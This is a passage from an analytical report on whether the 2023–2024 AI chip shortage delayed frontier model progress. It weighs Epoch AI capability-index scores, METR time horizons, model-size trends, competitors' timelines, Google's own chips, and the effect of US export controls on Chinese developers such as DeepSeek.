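A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The published index uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each model, according to Epoch AI. It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

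The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude models do better on coding and worse on images than the formula predicts. Still, Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

The spacing of the scale is also partly a modelling choice, as *General capability* points out by comparing the index to IQ. A different scale could change how much a slow period and a fast one appear to differ, but a year in which scores barely changed would look flat on any reasonable scale.

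### The flat year

The next table shows the main record-holders after GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026, plus GPT-4.5.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed by the scale |
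| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

The record rose by 0.3 points in the 11.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and by 16.2 points in the next 9.6 months. The last part of the 16.2-point rise came from o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

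GPT-4's lead was exceptionally long. The next longest, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical leader has held it for about seven weeks. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at its launch. If so, the flat year partly reflects how good GPT-4 was.

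The length of that lead is uncertain because GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide. If its true score were at the bottom of the interval and every other score were correct, OpenAI's June 2023 update, which scored 121.9, would have passed it after three months. If its true score were at the top, no model would have passed it until o1-mini, after 18 months. The data also leave out Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023, which would have ended the lead about twelve weeks earlier if it had scored slightly above GPT-4.

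Each recalculation of the index also changes the gaps between models slightly. Claude 3 Opus was about 1.7 points ahead of GPT-4 in Ho and colleagues' paper, after conversion to the published scale. The gap was 0.8 points in data that Epoch AI compiled up to December 2025, and 0.3 points by September 2026. At the pace of progress before 2024, the drop from 1.7 to 0.3 points is equivalent to about two months of progress, as long as the delay the shortage should have caused. More revisions are likely, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 that moves the index to a new statistical method with new uncertainty estimates.

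### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that a change of slope on 8 April 2024 best fits the record scores. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6–11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13–18).

The speed-up is fairly well established. A bent line fitted better than a straight one in 80–90% of resampled datasets, depending on the measure of fit. Its date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, which covers nearly the whole shortage. One entry may have made the estimated date too early. The December 2025 data list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, but the later data split it into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The December data therefore seem to date about five points of Google's progress four months too early.

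The April 2024 break seems to have come too early to be explained by the end of the shortage. The wait for an H100 fell to 8–12 weeks that month, but it takes five to nine months to get from chip delivery to a released model, so chips delivered in April would have contributed to models released from about September.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend on four measures of capability. On three of them, including the index and METR's time horizons, two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. The fourth, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In the September 2026 data, the two lines rise by about 6 and 14 points a year. If that description is right, ordinary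 models improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and their pace did not change when chips became easier to get.

### METR's time horizons

Time horizons are a partly separate check because METR runs its own tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, then fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes.

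In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had tested, so most 2024 models have a horizon only on the old tasks. For the models METR didn't re-test, the old-task figures come from Epoch AI's published copy of METR's data. METR published the new-task figures below before it corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026.

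| Model | Release | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 (2.9–12.9) | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, later version | April 2024 | 6.6 (3.2–12.2) | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) | |
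| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 (17.6–84.4) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |

The horizons also had a flat period, but it ended a little later. They stayed between five and nine minutes until Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly doubled the record in June 2024. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 looked like a modest step forward on the old tasks, with a horizon 57% longer than the original's, but the difference almost disappears on the new tasks.

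METR's figures for how fast horizons double depend strongly on the starting date.

| Models released since | Doubling time on old tasks | Doubling time on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for the new tasks combines them with old-task results for models from before 2023. The figures drop from row to row partly because progress accelerated in 2024 and 2025, and partly because the lines start at different dates. A line that starts in 2024 rises more steeply than one that starts in 2023 because it leaves out the flat year and begins when the record was low for its date.

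### Gaps between releases

A developer short of chips might also take longer to release its next flagship. The models most exposed to the shortage came out between February and August 2024, so the next table compares the wait for each developer's new flagship in that period with the waits before and after it. The release dates come from Epoch AI's index data, except GPT-3.5's, which comes from the extended version.

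| Developer | Earlier gap (months) | Gap ending February–August 2024 (months) | Later gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: 12.0 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o: 14.0 | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5: 9.5 |
| Google | PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0: 6.9 | Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 1.5 Pro: 5.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash: 6.9 |
| Meta | LLaMA to Llama 2: 4.7 | Llama 2 to Llama 3: 9.0 | Llama 3 to Llama 4: 11.6 |
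| Anthropic | | Claude 2 to Claude 3: 7.7 | Claude 3 to Claude 3.5: 3.7 |

The gap between flagship releases lengthened slightly for OpenAI during the shortage and shortened for Google, which would make sense if Google's own chips protected it. But the gap grew most for Meta, which bought more H100s than almost anyone, and Meta's next gap was even longer, although chips were much easier to buy by then. These figures are weak evidence either way, because there is only one gap per developer during the shortage and no agreed definition of a flagship. For example, counting the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as a flagship would cut OpenAI's gap to about six months.

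The longer intervals between OpenAI's numbered models are more informative because Epoch AI also compared how much each model improved on the last. GPT-4 came 33.5 months after GPT-3 and had a time horizon 36 times as long. GPT-5 came 28.8 months after GPT-4 and had a time horizon 25 times as long. On average, the horizon doubled every 197 days over the first interval and every 189 days over the second, which included the whole shortage. On METR's new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's, or one doubling every 148 days. By August 2025, time horizons had not fallen behind their pace before GPT-4, though there could have been a temporary delay in between.

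### Where the trend line starts

Converting a flat year into a delay in months requires a starting model and a growth rate. The next table uses several starting models. For the index, it uses Epoch AI's pre-2024 rate of 8.3 points a year and Epoch's December 2025 data, the only edition that includes models from before 2023. For the horizons, it uses the old tasks and a doubling time of 196 days. Each entry shows how many months a model was behind the trend line, and negative numbers mean it was ahead.

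| Measure | Line starts from | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | GPT-4 | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| Index | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| Index | GLaM (December 2021) | −9 | 1 | −12 |
| Index | Epoch AI's fitted line | −8 | 3 | −10 |
| Horizon | GPT-4 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Horizon | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Horizon | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | −8 | 2 | −6 |

Claude 3 Opus was between one and twelve months late, depending on which model the trend line starts from. A line starting from GLaM, a large Google language model that scored 109.0 on the index, reaches only 119.4 by March 2023. GPT-4, at 125.8, then looks like an early jump, and the flat year after it looks like the trend catching up. If the line starts from GPT-3.5 instead, the flat year looks like a delay, because GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 was already high for its date.

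GPT-3.5 did well on the benchmarks in the index but had a time horizon of only 36 seconds in METR's tests, so GPT-4 looks slightly late after it on the index but eight months early on horizons. GPT-3.5's date is also debatable. Epoch AI's copy of METR's data dates the version METR tested to September 2023, while METR counts GPT-3.5 among the models from before 2023. The table uses March 2022, the date in the index data.

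GPT-3 is an uncertain starting point for the trend, even though it was an undisputed frontier model and came almost three years before GPT-4. METR's old-task horizons put GPT-4 almost exactly on the line from GPT-3, which favours the larger delay. But GPT-3's horizon was about nine seconds, with an interval of roughly four to fifteen seconds, and that interval alone could move the line by about five months in one direction or seven in the other.

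The early index scores are no more reliable. Epoch AI warns readers to be cautious about estimates from before 2023 because few benchmark results exist for those models. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, a width equal to more than two years of progress at 8.3 points a year. The four record-holders before GPT-4 also came out within 14 weeks of each other, between December 2021 and March 2022. Their scores rose by 14.6 points, or about 55 points a year, which isn't a plausible rate to extend to 2024. The index alone therefore can't establish a growth rate for the period before GPT-4.

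Epoch AI's fitted line does not depend on one starting model, and it puts Claude 3 Opus three months late. The line's position in the table is a reconstruction from the published slopes and scores. Epoch AI fitted the line to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and later models as well as earlier ones. If the shortage lowered scores in early 2024, it also lowered the line, so the measured delay is too small. The line for ordinary models in the September 2026 data has the same problem. It puts GPT-4 six months early and Claude 3 Opus five months late, and scores are back on the line by September 2024.

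Whether scores recovered also depends on which models are included. On the index, o1 was ahead of every trend line by December 2024. GPT-4.5, which was released two months later and is not a reasoning model, was still about seven months behind the trend line from GPT-4.

### The smallest delay the scores could show

A delayed model scores lower on a given date than it would have otherwise. The next table converts delays into score reductions, using the same growth rates as before.

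| Delay (months) | Index points lost | Reduction in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 19% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 42% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 66% |

A four-month delay would lower a score by less than three index points. The 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus is 6.7 points wide, and GPT-4's is wider. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 5.7 points in either direction, or eight months of progress. The errors are probably partly shared, because the two models took some of the same benchmarks, and that would make the comparison more precise.

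Epoch AI publishes a band around its trend for ordinary models that should contain the next record-holder's score 90% of the time. In late February 2024, the trend was at 129.1 and the bottom of the band was at 123.5. A model would have had to score 5.6 points below the trend to drop out of the band, and the trend takes ten and a half months to rise that much. A delay of that length would be detectable only about half the time, because random scatter would push the score above the band's lower edge as often as below it. The delay would have to be about 16 months to have an 80% chance of being detected.

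A delay is easier to detect across several models than in one. If five models were all late by the same amount and their errors were independent, a delay of about five months would have an even chance of being detected, and one of seven months an 80% chance. These figures are optimistic, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors and the trend line is uncertain.

A change in slope is no easier to detect. Losing two months in a year would have lowered that year's progress from 8.3 points to 6.9, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 6 to 11 for the earlier slope. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, a far larger change than a slowdown of one-sixth. With a moderate amount of noise, their method detected the doubling within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which none had occurred,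 and they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

The time horizons are about as imprecise. GPT-4's interval extends roughly a factor of two either way, which is six and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 196 days. If two models had independent errors of that size, comparing them would not reveal a delay shorter than about ten months. The true threshold is lower because METR gives every model much the same tasks, so many errors cancel out. But switching to the new tasks changed the apparent progress between the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by about four months, twice the delay expected from the missing chips.

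## What else could explain the flat year after GPT-4?

Five months after GPT-4 came out, Romero (2023) wrote in a newsletter article, *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break*, that AI progress was slowing down and that the lull could last until 2024. Two weeks later, in *AI Companies Have Exhausted Human-Made Data* (2023), he wrote that companies were delaying plans and changing schedules, and could only wait for Nvidia to make more chips. He thought GPT-5 might come later than expected, while Google's Gemini seemed to be on schedule.

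Romero got the dates right, since no model overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until the end of February 2024. But he could hardly have observed a slowdown in August 2023, because GPT-4 had come out almost three years after GPT-3 and five months without a successor was normal.

He also didn't blame chips alone. In *ChatGPT Killed the Old AI* (2023) he cited a lack of major new algorithms since the 2017 transformer, and in the series' third part he added that companies had used up the text on the internet. The claim about text looks wrong, since Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024 (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, 2024). Algorithmic efficiency also kept improving about threefold a year.

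Other explanations have better support. Developers were making models cheaper to run, OpenAI's rivals needed time to catch up, and very large training runs were hard to carry out.

### Why leading models became smaller

Frontier models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-1 and GPT-3, from 117 million parameters to 175 billion, and another tenfold to GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. On that trend, they would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) instead estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

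OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Erdil estimated them from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. A model of GPT-4's size could not comfortably run that fast on the hardware of the time. Erdil warned that his estimate for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two, but even then the model would be several times smaller than GPT-4.

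He gave most weight to the jump in inference demand after ChatGPT. Sardana and colleagues show how demand changes the best size for a model. Serving takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six for training, so the total over a model's life is:

total operations = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens served)

In the formula, N is the number of parameters. A smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more text, which is called overtraining. For a developer who wants the quality of a well-balanced model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much text as the larger model. Training then takes 29% more operations (13.6 / 30 × 2.84 = 1.29), but serving each token takes 55% fewer.

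Overtraining reduces capability when the training budget is fixed. In this example, the smaller model would be only as good as a well-balanced one trained with 22% less compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about two months of growth, the same as the delay that the missing chips should have caused. The loss may be larger in extreme cases. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models and found that the models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

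Overtraining also lets training compute rise while a model stays the same size. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained the newer one on about 7.5 times as much text. Llama 3 70B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index.

Erdil's next cause is a correction to the scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters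 and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget.

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter may explain little of the change after GPT-4, because OpenAI could already have used it for that model. Hoffmann and colleagues published the rule in March 2022, about when OpenAI's cluster for GPT-4 started running. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule gives the best result only for a fixed training budget, and it ignores the cost of serving the model.

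Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model generates high-quality training text for the small one. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by distillation.

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. If a model generates ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, generating tokens at the user's reading speed is no longer fast enough, so a small, fast model becomes more valuable.

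Synthetic data is training text that a model generates. The developer uses extra compute to produce better text, so total training compute can rise without a larger model or more tokens.

A chip shortage would strengthen some of these causes:

| Cause of smaller models | Would a chip shortage strengthen it? |
|---|---|
| Inference demand | Yes, if chips for serving are the hardest to get |
| Distillation | Yes, for the same reason, although the developer must train the large model first |
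| Chinchilla scaling laws | No, they predate the shortage and hold for any training budget |
| Test-time compute | Partly, since reasoning uses many inference chips, but its main cause was a research advance |
| Synthetic data | Probably not, since generating the text takes more chips |

Inference demand is the hardest cause to separate from the shortage because ChatGPT's success produced both. Even if every H100 had arrived on time, developers would still have had millions of new users and a reason to serve them cheaply. The formula for total operations doesn't include chip prices, so if a shortage makes training and serving equally more expensive, the best model size stays the same. A shortage favors smaller models only when it limits serving more than training.

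OpenAI seems to have been in that position in 2023, when its service was unreliable and it paused new subscriptions. That October, Semafor's *The blockchain could rescue the AI boom's chip shortage* described researchers who were shrinking models and looking for cheaper ways to handle prompts because chips were scarce. Erdil doesn't list the shortage among his causes, but it probably reinforced a change that demand had already started.

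### How long it took to match GPT-4

GPT-4's long lead also depended on how late its rivals started. The next table shows when each developer first released a model that scored at least as high as the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

| Developer | First model to match GPT-4 | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 12.9 |
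| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 version | 14.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 16.4 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order could easily change. Google's date could also be earlier, since the index leaves out Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Much of this time would have passed even without a shortage. If a rival had ordered chips the week after GPT-4's release, they would have arrived in 8 to 12 weeks, assuming the wait that buyers faced once the H100 queue had cleared. A model released five to nine months after delivery would then have come 7 to 12 months after GPT-4. Anthropic took 11.6 months, within that range. Google took two months longer than the top of the range and Meta four, but Google already had a large fleet of its own chips. Mistral, a French start-up with far less money than Meta, matched GPT-4 one day after Meta.

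The need to catch up can't explain why OpenAI took almost 13 months to beat its own model. One reason is that the company was working to reduce costs. By November 2024 it was selling a model better than GPT-4 at a sixth of the price, and a capability index doesn't measure that large drop in price.

OpenAI also had no reason to expect another jump on the scale of GPT-3 to GPT-4 so soon. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and that repeating the jump would take up to a million GPUs. The largest known cluster in November 2024 had 100,000. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You calculated that a hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which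 he considered unrealistic. One such jump every three years would still need fivefold growth a year and would put GPT-4's hundredfold successor in 2026. A developer could have released an intermediate model much sooner, though, and the absence of one still needs explaining.

### Difficult runs and disappointing returns

Very large training runs can take a long time even after the chips arrive. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) describes the difficulties. It is a talk by a former Microsoft system architect who supported the training of a very large model there and now works for the technology company VAST.

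Developers wanted to train on the newest GPUs, which came straight off the production line, along with new processors, network cards and software. Once thousands of chips were running together, rare faults appeared that normal testing misses, often with error messages nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the run day and night while the company paid for idle chips. A run could also look stable at first and then fail to learn properly, wasting weeks of work.

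These problems would have slowed any developer moving from A100s to H100s in 2023. But the talk is mainly about GPT-4.5, GPT-4's large successor. Microsoft announced a new supercomputer for it in May 2024, and OpenAI released it in February 2025. The difficulties with GPT-4.5 may help to explain why the largest known runs were behind their trend in 2024, but they are weak evidence about 2023. The speaker also had only 90 minutes to prepare and called the account partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly editorial.

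Larger training runs may also have produced smaller gains than developers had hoped. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar problems at other companies. By then, Anthropic and Google had improved their medium-sized models but not their largest ones, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra.

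Booth points out that the people commenting on these reports had a lot at stake. Anthropic, whose business depended on further progress, said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the gains from bigger models had levelled off, and his new company had less computing power than its rivals. Sevilla thought staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected too much, such as a model that could write a PhD thesis.

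GPT-4.5 supports the more pessimistic view. OpenAI, You believed, judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI also charged 15 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o. From that price, and assuming similar profit margins, the Microsoft architect inferred that running one copy took about 120 GPUs, compared with eight for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Transformer.

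Disappointing returns from larger training runs can't explain most of the flat year because nobody is known to have tried a run much larger than GPT-4's during it. The largest known run, Gemini Ultra, used about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. The evidence of weak returns comes from late 2024 and 2025. But if returns were already falling in 2023, extra chips would have added less capability than the scaling laws predict, and the shortage would have delayed the frontier by less than the estimated two months.

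Chip supply and the returns to pretraining also affected each other. Transformer attributes the pause in pretraining growth both to a lack of GPUs and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's, would take at least 200,000 GPUs by You's estimate. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, so such a run would have used a large part of them for about three months. A developer could reasonably use those chips for customers and experiments instead. But this constraint arose long after the wait for H100s had ended, so the 2023 shortage didn't cause it.

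### How reasoning models could hide a delay

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, in September 2024, just after the period when the shortage should have had its greatest effect. Their jump in test scores makes any earlier delay harder to see.

By December 2024 OpenAI's o1 was ahead of the trend line from GPT-4, so the frontier appeared to have fully recovered. The best model without reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was about eight months behind the same line. Starting the line from an earlier model would shrink that gap, but the difference between the two models would remain.

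The recovery is therefore poor evidence that the shortage did no harm. OpenAI found a new source of progress, which could have hidden a continuing delay in the older kind.

The shortage might also have changed when reasoning models arrived. If OpenAI had to postpone experiments in 2023, it might have reached o1 a few months sooner with more chips. But if large pretraining runs had been easy, the company might have put less effort into reasoning. The Microsoft architect inferred that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older supercomputer, since Microsoft had mentioned only one huge new machine and GPT-4.5 was using it. If so, the shortage is less likely to have delayed o1's final training run, but this doesn't rule out delays to the experiments before it.

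### Google as a comparison

Google designed its own accelerators and didn't depend on Nvidia's allocations, so it should have gained on its rivals if waiting for H100s held them back. That seemed likely in August 2023, when *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) called Google the most compute-rich company in the world. The article forecast that Google's pretraining compute would reach five times GPT-4's by the end of the year and could reach 20 times by the end of 2024.

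Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, used about half the forecast compute, and Google is not known to have done a larger training run in 2024. Patel and Nishball also assumed that OpenAI's stock of GPUs would quadruple over two years, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power nearly quadrupled in 2024 alone.

The next table lists each developer's estimated computing power and its best score on the index. It leaves out reasoning models, which only one of the four developers, OpenAI, had in the index data for 2024.

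| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | Best score, end of 2023 | Best score, June 2024 | Best score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 116.9 | 127.2 | 135.2 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 126.2 | 128.8 | 129.4 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 113.6 | 122.6 | 129.0 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 121.1 | 130.0 | 134.3 |

Google was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2024, when models trained on chips from the worst months of the shortage were coming out. Anthropic led, though it had about half of Google DeepMind's computing power. Meta had bought more H100s in 2023 than anyone except Microsoft, but had the lowest scores of the four. By December Google led among non-reasoning models, though its lead over Anthropic was less than a point, and OpenAI had moved on to o1.

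This counts against the idea that chips alone decided who led, but it is weak evidence about the shortage, for several reasons.

There is no estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2023, when the queue for chips was long, and the 2024 estimate is very uncertain. Google probably had more AI computing power than any other company in 2024, with TPUs equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. But DeepMind had only part of it. It is quite unclear how the large cloud companies divide their chips among AI labs, other products and cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

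Google did not have to wait for Nvidia's chips and already had many older TPUs, but the shortage still limited its expansion because its new TPUs needed the same scarce packaging and memory as the H100. TSMC had to divide its packaging capacity among Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*.

Google's expected benefit was also too small to detect. If it had escaped a two-month delay that hit everyone else, it would have gained one to two index points on them, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

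Four developers are too few to show a reliable pattern. Even if their scores had ranked in exactly the same order as their computing power, that match would occur by chance one time in 24. Luck with a single training run could change the order.

The companies also differ in ways unrelated to chips. Patel and Nishball describe a memo that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, wrote at Google before the release of GPT-3. He predicted that language models would come to dominate the world's computing, and most of Google's decision-makers ignored him. Google then spent part of 2023 combining its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. It could have lost more time by starting late and reorganising than its chips saved.

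Google's position since then shows that owning chips is different from using them. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but Google DeepMind itself had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI's 1.7 million. More than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, a competitor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*. In Epoch AI's index data, the best Google model released by the end of July 2026 scored 154.6, and Anthropic's best scored 162.5.

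## Do the limits on China and the 2026 shortage show a clearer effect?

Neither case gives a better estimate of how much the 2023–2024 shortage slowed frontier progress. The limits on China had a clearer cause, US export controls, and took away far more computing power, but they affected companies that were already behind and could copy the leaders. Since mid-2024 the best new Chinese models have been about three to eight months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than before the controls began to have an effect. The 2026 shortage came from a surge in demand, as in 2023, and any effect on capability would barely have begun to appear in the scores published so far.

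### What the export controls took away

The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia twice designed a weaker chip that met the rules, and each time the government later banned that chip too. The dates and sales shares below come from Epoch AI.

| Period | Best Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Compared with the unrestricted chips | Share of Nvidia's sales |
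|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | A100 | The same | |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | Slower links between chips | About 20% |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | None of this class | | |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | About 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic | About 13% |
| From April 2025 | None, with H200 sales expected in 2026 | | |

In their first year, the controls did little harm to Chinese buyers. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 and cost about the same. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the time. For the three quarters that ended in October 2023, that share would be about $4.5 billion of computing hardware, or roughly 150,000 H800s at $30,000 each. Chinese companies were also buying in anticipation of the next ban. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before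 the first controls.

The H20 was a much bigger step down. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million of them in 2024 for more than $12 billion. In 16-bit arithmetic, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, less than a third of what Microsoft alone bought that year. The same $12 billion would have bought about 425,000 H100s at Epoch AI's average price, so the controls cut the training compute Chinese buyers got for their money by about two-thirds. The loss was smaller for inference because the H20 kept fast memory.

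Two-thirds is probably too high for Chinese developers as a whole, since they could also buy chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon and rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government moved to block that rental only in November 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that also mentions smuggled chips. Nobody has a reliable total for chips from these sources.

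Chinese developers have nonetheless said the limits have hurt them. DeepSeek's chief executive complained about the chip ban, and in its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro because of a smaller training budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. That difference is due partly to money and partly to chips.

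### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of a strong model built under the controls. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally export to China until October 2023. The run took about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia had sold China roughly 70 times that many H800s in the months before the ban, so the controls could hardly have prevented a run of that size.

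V3 took about a tenth of the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and scored four points higher on Epoch AI's index, though it came out five months later. Most of the saving came from its design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

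6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on almost the same amount of text but used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used only a fraction of its parameters for each one. Mixture-of-experts designs were not a response to the export controls, since Google's GLaM used one in 2021, before the controls began.

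V3's efficiency gain over GPT-4 was also only a little better than the usual pace. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with about a seventh of its compute. V3 used about a sixth and scored seven points higher.

Comparing DeepSeek with a developer that had plenty of chips is a better way to test whether scarcity made it unusually efficient. OpenAI published details of its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

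| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.7 |

The two models are about equally efficient, and OpenAI had far more computing power than DeepSeek. This suggests that any leading developer could have found the methods, even without a shortage of computing power. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have trained its small model on text from its larger ones, and DeepSeek may have trained on text from American models.

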